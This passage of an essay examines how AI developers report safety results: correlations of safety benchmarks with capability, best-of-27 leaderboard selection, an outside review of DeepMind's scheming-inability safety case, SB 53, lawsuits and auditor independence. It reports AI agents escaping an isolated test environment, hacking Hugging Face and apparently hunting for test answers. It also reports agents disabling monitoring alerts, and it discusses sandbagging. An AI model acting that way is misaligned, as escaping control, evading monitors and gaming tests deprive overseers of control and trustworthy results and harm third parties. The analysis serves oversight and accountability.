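where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the two lists rank four models identically except for one pair of neighbours, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Many of the benchmarks were about that close. In the table a higher score always means a safer model.

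| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| TAP | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
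| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. A company could train a larger model, do nothing further about safety, and truthfully announce record results on ETHICS and TruthfulQA. The same model would probably be more sycophantic and know more about weapons, but the company could leave those results out of its announcement.

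The choice of formula can have a similar effect. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time, while model B gives every answer 100% and is right 90% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.10, so B scores better because it is right more often. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

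Ren and colleagues give one example of a company misusing a benchmark. Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety, but the test's creators had intended that part only as a comparison for the harder questions. Its correlation with capability was 76.8%. Ren and colleagues describe DeepMind's use of it as a mistake, and nothing suggests it was deliberate.

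A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that gives patients fewer false answers is safer in that respect, even if the company's safety research did not cause the improvement. Researchers can also use TruthfulQA fairly to test a safeguard by comparing a model's results before and after adding it. The correlations are now dated, since the study covered models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and Ren and colleagues expected the figures to change as training methods did.

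They attribute safetywashing to public relations, the wish to please funders, and what they call "safety by association". In their view, people often treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it, when the same text under other names would pass as ordinary capability work. This is an impression they did not measure. If it is accurate, the author list works as a safety credential, and a respected name could be worth adding even if nobody cites the paper. Paper mills work the other way, since their customers want a paper to improve the author's reputation.

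### Publishing the best of 27 scores

The best-documented case of selective reporting of results comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and LMArena turns the votes into ratings. The ratings mainly measure how much people like a model's answers, not whether the model is dangerous.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that in March 2025 Meta was privately testing 27 variants on the leaderboard, shortly before it released Llama 4. Another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images brought the total to 43. Google tested 10 between January and March. LMArena published scores only for models that a company went on to release, so the others stayed private. (The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the same figure of 27 but calls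 Meta "one provider".)

Selection raises the published score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose all 27 have the same true rating, μ, and random error with a standard deviation of σ affects each measured rating. The probability that every measurement falls below μ + *x*σ is

Φ(*x*)²⁷,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single one does. This equals one half when Φ(*x*) is about 0.975, which makes *x* about 1.95. The average is slightly higher, so a company that picks the best of the 27 can expect a score about two standard deviations above the true one.

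Singh and colleagues showed how large the random error can be by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high by chance.

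LMArena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but picking the best score exploits that noise. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes the better point that people keep voting after a model's release, which shrinks the advantage gained from picking the best score. If there are as many new votes as old ones, the expected advantage halves. LMArena put it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to disappear as more votes arrived.

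LMArena also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by 100 points or more, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. The criticism is fair, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. An advantage of 10 to 20 points is more believable and can still move a model up several places. When the variants differ in quality, part of any gain is real, because the company has found its better model.

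The two sides disagree about fairness as well. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It did not dispute the count of 27. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The blogger Simon Willison thought LMArena's first response had avoided the main issue, that a company could test dozens of models and publish only the highest score.

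A company could use the same method to make a model look less dangerous, by reporting only its lowest score from several runs. Say a model's true score on a weapons test is 62%, the company's threshold is 60%, and random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. One run has a 25% chance of scoring below the threshold, but the chance that at least one of five runs does is 77%. The company could then publish that run's score without altering it. McCaslin and colleagues warned that tricks from leaderboards might spread to safety tests, but they gave no example of a company doing this. Publishing the number of runs and their average would prevent this kind of selection.

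### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Scheming means that a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
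2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested the premises in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They had the published paper, Google DeepMind's safety framework, the Gemini model card and the scientific literature, but no internal documents. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid copying the others' opinions. They then checked its logic, worked out how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three arguments against the conclusion.

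The reviewers found that important terms were unclear. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so they adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. Google DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It limited the case to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its 185,000 employees and control of Android, Chrome and Search. It also did not give a date or event after which the case would no longer apply, although the company was working to improve some of the abilities the model supposedly lacked.

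The first premise depended on the claim that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind described its evidence for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short passage comparing models with employees. They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

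Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both events were accidents, so neither shows how well supervisors would detect deliberate sabotage. But CrowdStrike's update shows that one bad change can cause severe damage if it reaches the right system. A scheming model might need to deceive its supervisors only once, which is much easier than hiding for months. The first premise is therefore weaker than Google DeepMind assumed.

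For the second premise, Google DeepMind relied on tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had mostly failed. The reviewers saw the results as moderate evidence that the model could not do those particular tasks reliably, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use. They noted that Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Probably no developer could meet that standard at present, and the reviewers said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

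They also argued that human supervisors get tired and tend to trust automated systems, and that a model can produce more work than anyone can check. Their final argument was that the safety case included no evidence about how the company works, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power require in addition to product tests.

The reviewers also found Google DeepMind's evaluations thoughtful, praised the company for releasing them openly, and said its safety case was unusually explicit about its structure and some of the objections to it. Claiming that the model was unable to scheme also avoided the harder task of proving that it would not scheme if it could.

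Some of the criticism depends on the standard the reviewers chose. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it as if a deployment decision depended on it. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, a technique meant to counter the developer's bias. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped create the method they applied, and a few complaints, such as the objection to an "either/or" argument, are partly about form. The undefined terms are a more serious problem because they would matter under any method. Google DeepMind made a broad claim on narrow evidence, but it did not conceal this, because it published enough for outsiders to notice.

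### Reporting standards

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to make such gaps easier to find. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge and has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the test and its scoring, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with humans or other models, and the interpretation. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it, and no points otherwise. The researchers consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies.

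Several rules make evasion harder. The information must appear in the report itself, so human scores published only in another paper don't count. Specific questions, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key, replaced vague ones about how the company developed a test. A company may withhold dangerous details, but it must show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

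Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the three reports from spring 2025. The table gives the highest number of applicable criteria that each company at least partly met for any one test.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | 26% |

These companies were among the most open at the time, and they wrote their reports before STREAM existed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each partly met by at least one company, so every company could have improved its report by copying the others. Scoring involves judgement, and Reed and colleagues accepted that reasonable people might disagree with some of their assessments, which they sent to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

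A good score on STREAM does not mean that a model is safe, or even that the company tested it well. McCaslin and colleagues warned that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed". A company could ask its model ten easy questions with little connection to weapons, describe every detail of the procedure, and score very well. Readers of the report could see how poor the test was, but a regulator or customer who looked only at the score would not notice.

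*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach, combining 101,955 published results for 5,816 models in one database. For each result, readers can see whether anyone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports agree. The researchers set no pass mark because they wanted to expose omissions without ranking anyone.

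The database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer, for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries on average included none of these settings, and the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them. Only 1.8% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Three organisations gave OpenAI's GPT-5 scores between 84.7% and 98.9% on the same set of mathematics problems.

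Most of these benchmarks measure general ability, and part of the data comes from leaderboards that publish little besides a score. A missing setting is therefore weak evidence that a company wanted to hide something, but it does make the result harder for outsiders to check. Reuel and colleagues, like the designers of STREAM, caution that their completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor".

### The unflattering results that companies publish

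A company that cared only about looking safe would leave out much of what these reports contain, and paper-mill customers have no reason to produce anything comparable. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google DeepMind published scores that put the model level with human experts or above them on six tests of potentially dangerous knowledge. It did not include the experts' scores for comparison, but anyone could add them, and Reed and colleagues did. Google DeepMind also listed objections to its own safety case. OpenAI acknowledged in its o3 report that its tests showed only a lower bound on what the model could do. Anthropic ran a controlled trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, and described it in the model's report.

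Many developers publish far less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found safety information for 376 of them, but this was often only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without a description of any test.

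Some of the dangerous capabilities that companies report also make their models more attractive to customers. A model that outperforms virologists may alarm a regulator, but it will impress a pharmaceutical company. Reporting that a safeguard failed has no such benefit, so it is better evidence of candour than reporting a high score on a difficult science test.

A company can publish unfavourable results and still report selectively. If it withheld four out of five unfavourable studies, it would still publish some, and readers would think it was open about its problems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

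Independent testing provides a partial check. In the *Evaluation Cards* database, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on benchmarks where models carry out tasks on their own, but for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. A company would gain little by hiding a poor score on a public test that outsiders are likely to run anyway. But without the company's permission, outsiders cannot run Anthropic's 33 private questions about biological weapons or test a model that a company keeps for internal use.

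## Legal cases and agreements with outside evaluators

No journal editor can retract an AI company's misleading safety report. Governments can sue the company and outside evaluators can contradict it, but both depend heavily on information that the company holds.

### What SB 53 requires companies to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The act does not cover models trained with less computing power, even if they are dangerous. From 2027, California's technology department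 must advise every year on whether to change these definitions.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, which results would concern it and what it would do about them. The developer decides what the framework says but must then follow it. It must also review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

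By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. The report has to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested and which shaped the law, had called for ways to verify safety claims independently and for "safe harbors", meaning legal protection for outsiders who test models. SB 53 does not require companies to use outside evaluators and does not provide a safe harbour.

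SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's control. A company that exaggerated how well its chatbot protects children or avoids stereotypes would not break SB 53, though it might break consumer law.

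The public learns less about models that a company uses internally. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

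Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, but a model's escape from control counts only if it kills or injures someone, causes catastrophic harm, or involves a particular kind of deception. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake.

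### False statements, omissions and fines

SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still be illegal.

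A court could find selective reporting "misleading" even when the published score is accurate. Suppose a company runs a weapons test five times, gets four worrying scores, and publishes only the fifth as evidence that its model is safe. The case would be much harder to prove if the company listed the fifth score among many others and drew no conclusion from it.

The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company that leaves out a required report or ignores a promise in its framework cannot use it. Outsiders can also find these faults more easily than false results, because anyone can compare the framework with the system card. Showing that a published result is false usually requires the test records or a witness.

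Companies may redact reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the removed details were dangerous or just embarrassing.

Employees who assess or manage these risks are the most likely witnesses. The law protects them from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But legislators removed the protection for contractors, according to the Assembly's analysis. An outside evaluator working at a company under contract would probably not be protected, even with the same access as an employee.

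A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The original maximum was $10 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, although smaller developers of frontier models are also forbidden to mislead the public.

The smallest company that counts as large takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. Following the rules can cost far more. In August, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported the company's statement that tighter security for testing and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that considered only the fine would often do better to pay it. (OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules, since smaller competitors would find the costs harder to absorb, as the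 head of one AI company told Fortune.)

### The Midas Project's complaints

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that had reached the company's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity, without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's safety report.

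This reply shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. OpenAI wrote the sentence, decided what it meant and judged whether the model met the condition. Its interpretation may have been honest, but it published the clarification in the same report that announced the release.

The September complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI published the framework required by SB 53, in which it said it would assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign each risk a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a tier for any of these risks in its major releases since then, including GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

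OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, an internal policy it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices match particular regulations. OpenAI did not present Astra as harmless, since it gave the model its highest rating for cyber risk under the older policy. The Midas Project objected that this policy does not assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just made prominent.

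The system cards list no tiers, but it is less certain that OpenAI broke the law. It may have failed to publish the results of its assessments, if it assigned tiers and kept them private, or failed to follow its framework, if it never assigned them. A court might also accept the older assessments as an adequate substitute, at least for the risks they covered. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that cannot bring the case itself, alleged at least three violations in 2026. If a court found exactly three, the fines could total at most $3 million.

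Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are". Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, since a detailed framework gives critics more to compare with a system card and creates more opportunities to fail. SB 53 lets a company remove an inconvenient promise if it publishes the change and a justification.

### The lawsuits against AI companies

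Several lawsuits rely on older laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, which cover a wider range of safety claims. In June 2026, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Its complaint alleges that the company misrepresented ChatGPT, that the product contributed to suicides and mass shootings, and that minors have become addicted to a tool that imitates compassion in order to collect their data. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) mentions several other lawsuits, which allege that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes.

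Florida's case concerns what OpenAI told ordinary customers, who are unlikely to have read a system card. It could still affect safety reports, because a court would have to decide how much evidence a company needs before it can call a product safe.

The Hugging Face attack led a group of attorneys general to warn OpenAI on 4 August that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cited press reports that earlier tests had run with the monitoring disconnected and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of test data. The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

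California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta alleges a false safety claim, whereas the Midas Project's September complaint is about a missing assessment.

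The parties agree on much of what happened. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that the incident involved about 700 agents over two and a half days. Hugging Face found that someone had accessed five customer datasets and that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. If they had found the answers and nobody had noticed, OpenAI could have published a false test score without any employee cheating.

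OpenAI disputes the blame. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. OpenAI pointed to the technical report it had published, a separate independent report it had commissioned, and its new safeguards.

The complaint contains the most useful number for judging selective reporting. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both figures describe the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of them. The larger figure reportedly came from OpenAI itself, so it is stronger than most allegations in a lawsuit. But no court has examined it, and the two counts may use different definitions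 or dates.

Even if the figures are right, OpenAI did not necessarily break the law by leaving out more than 50 incidents. SB 53 does not require companies to publish every loss of control, and most such events would not meet its definition of a critical safety incident. The omission would be deceptive if OpenAI presented the 27 incidents as a complete list or used the small number to reassure people. It would be much less serious if the company described them as examples.

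Bonta also noted OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. This episode is closer to SB 53's definition, which includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Such deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so the public cannot tell from the office's records whether OpenAI filed one about this episode.

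The two sides also disagree about the investigation. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the case reaches discovery, the court may get records that no outside reader of a system card could obtain.

The suit asks for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as Smalley explained. There are two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be

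80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Counting every customer misled by a statement would instead bring the total to $5 billion if there were a million of them. The complaint also asks for restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. A company has much more reason to fear these remedies than a $1 million fine.

On 12 November, four days before Bonta, the advocacy groups Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order rather than money. The groups argue that the companies are building systems they cannot control and have no realistic plan to prevent harm.

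Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. They quote the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", as well as risks that Anthropic described in documents for its planned share sale. The plaintiffs treat these warnings as accurate, so their complaint is not about exaggerated safety claims. The case could still make companies less open about risks, because lawyers who see candid statements used in court may advise their clients to make fewer of them. But companies also have a legal reason to disclose serious risks, since investors can sue under securities law if a company conceals them.

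All of these suits are at an early stage. The complaints are one side's account, and none is a finding that a company lied.

### What a company and a buyer of authorship risk

The publisher and employer of someone who bought an authorship slot have different powers from those of an attorney general.

| | Buyer of an authorship slot | Large AI developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The publisher, conference or employer | The California attorney general |
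| What they need to show | That the paper or its author list is unreliable | An omission, a broken promise or a materially misleading statement |
| Direct penalty | Retraction, and sometimes a ban or the loss of a job | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Who bears it | Every named author, including honest ones | The company |

A buyer who pays the median price of $788 for first authorship may lose a degree or a career if an employer investigates. For most buyers on IEEE's list, the only known consequence so far is a retraction, which they can blame on a co-author.

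A large AI company can afford the fine under SB 53, and its researchers and managers do not personally pay it, so the law is a weaker deterrent for the people who decide what goes into a system card. They have more to fear from losing colleagues' trust or being questioned under oath, and a manager who expects a bonus after a successful release may fear a delay even more.

Investigators found thousands of advertised papers by matching titles, and IEEE could retract them without a trial. Nobody has a comparable list of misleading safety reports, and an attorney general has to choose a suspect, demand records and persuade a court. This process is practical for a few prominent cases but not for checking every system card.

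### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. But verifying a claim about a model's abilities takes specialists, and for now most of them work for the companies or under agreements with them.

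Developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Some evaluators work at a company's invitation, which may limit what they can report. Others work for a fee, which creates a conflict of interest. Developers have also restricted information about their models and given evaluators very short deadlines.

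An evaluator that relies on a company's invitations to test its models may be as reluctant to offend the company as one that relies on its fees. An organisation that refuses all payment from developers may still need early access to new models to attract staff and donations, and a company could punish it for a harsh report by not inviting it back.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Inside access should help with one of the main faults of earlier reviews, since the six people who examined Google DeepMind's safety case had no internal documents. An evaluator inside the company could look for missing test runs, ask staff why they changed a threshold, and examine unreleased models.

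Access is much less useful to the public if the evaluator cannot publish. Kalkar and colleagues note that disputes over publication have begun to threaten the independence of these arrangements. Companies have a legitimate interest in removing a working method of attack or a trade secret from a report. But if a company can also remove an unfavourable conclusion, readers will see only the evaluations that turned out well. An agreement should therefore let the company object to particular details but not veto the findings, and a third party should settle disagreements.

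Close contact can also change an evaluator's judgement without any threat. The pool of qualified people is small, and many evaluators share friends, former employers and opinions about AI risk with the staff they assess. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could produce an ideological "monoculture". *Trust but Verify* illustrates how small the field is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to it and co-led the 2025 California report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential reports. None of these moves is improper, but they show why evaluators can still share a company's point of view when they work for a different employer.

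### A common fund for independent verification

Kalkar and colleagues propose a stronger role for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Under their proposal, the evaluator would record its questions, methods and required evidence before testing. It could still explore unexpected problems, but would have to report those results separately. This would make it harder to run many tests and present the most favourable one as the original plan.

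If a company refused to provide information, an arbitration authority would decide whether it had to. An evaluator could also conclude that the evidence was insufficient for a judgement, and would have to disclose this. Without that option, a company might gain by withholding the records most likely to reveal a problem. In Michigan, even a state auditor struggled to examine the unemployment agency's software because the agency depended on an outside developer that did not supply complete and timely data.

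After receiving the findings, the company could correct a fault or dispute the conclusion, and unresolved objections would stay on the record. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of the result, what the evaluation covered and its limitations. This would protect secrets but leave ordinary readers relying on a summary, much as they rely on a system card now. Unlike now, an oversight body would have seen the full report and could object to a misleading summary.

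Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators be paid from a common fund instead of by the companies they test. The arrangement is meant to avoid burdening taxpayers. A protected reserve within the fund would pay for a second opinion when a company disputed a finding. The fund's administrator would choose a panel with no involvement in the original evaluation to give that opinion. Kalkar and colleagues adapted the panel from British financial regulation, in which the regulator can order an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense.

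A fund would make it easier for an evaluator to criticise a company, but only if the company could not influence the administrator's choices. If developers controlled the board, or could reject evaluators without giving a reason, evaluators would still depend on them. The fund also would not guarantee access to a model or increase the small number of specialists. The researchers have an interest in the proposal, since their organisations include the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, which could benefit from greater demand for outside testing. That does not make their argument wrong, and they acknowledge that much of the necessary system does not yet exist.

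### Laws on AI auditors

Recent state laws create parts of such a system, but only Illinois has made audits of frontier companies compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues summarise three of the laws as follows:

| Law | Main requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit of catastrophic risk every year | From 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want official status as independent verifiers must show expertise, independence and documented methods | By 2028 |
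| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state | By 2029 |

The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but does not name an authority to approve them. The effect of the independence requirement will depend largely on whether an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer's fees can count as independent, and the companies have a clear incentive to argue that it can.

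Under California's SB 813, the state will approve verifiers, but developers can choose whether to hire one. Registration under AB 1405 will make auditors easier to identify, but registration alone gives no more assurance about a particular audit than IEEE's name gave about peer review at a local conference.

Companies could also try to game official approval. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that allows the state to select up to five verification organisations for a trial, and companies that pass these organisations' checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A company expecting lawsuits would have a financial reason to look for the most lenient approved verifier. A state could reduce that risk by choosing each company's verifier, or by having a second organisation repeat a random sample of the checks.

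## Experiments on reviewers and auditors

Gujarat, a state in western India, has tried two safeguards on factory pollution audits. An outside body chose each factory's auditor, and a second organisation repeated a random sample of the measurements. Researchers randomly chose which factories would get the new system, so the remaining factories show what would have happened without it. No comparable trial with AI evaluators appears to exist.

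### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the more polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution control board a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. Under the original system the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The safeguards looked strict on paper, since the board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

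Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. At 233 of them, the researchers and the board made four changes:

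1. The researchers drew the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random, without warning the plant. They typically came about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

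Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

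Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. If plants had been aiming for that range, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. They did not, so the auditors must have invented many of their readings. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

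Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

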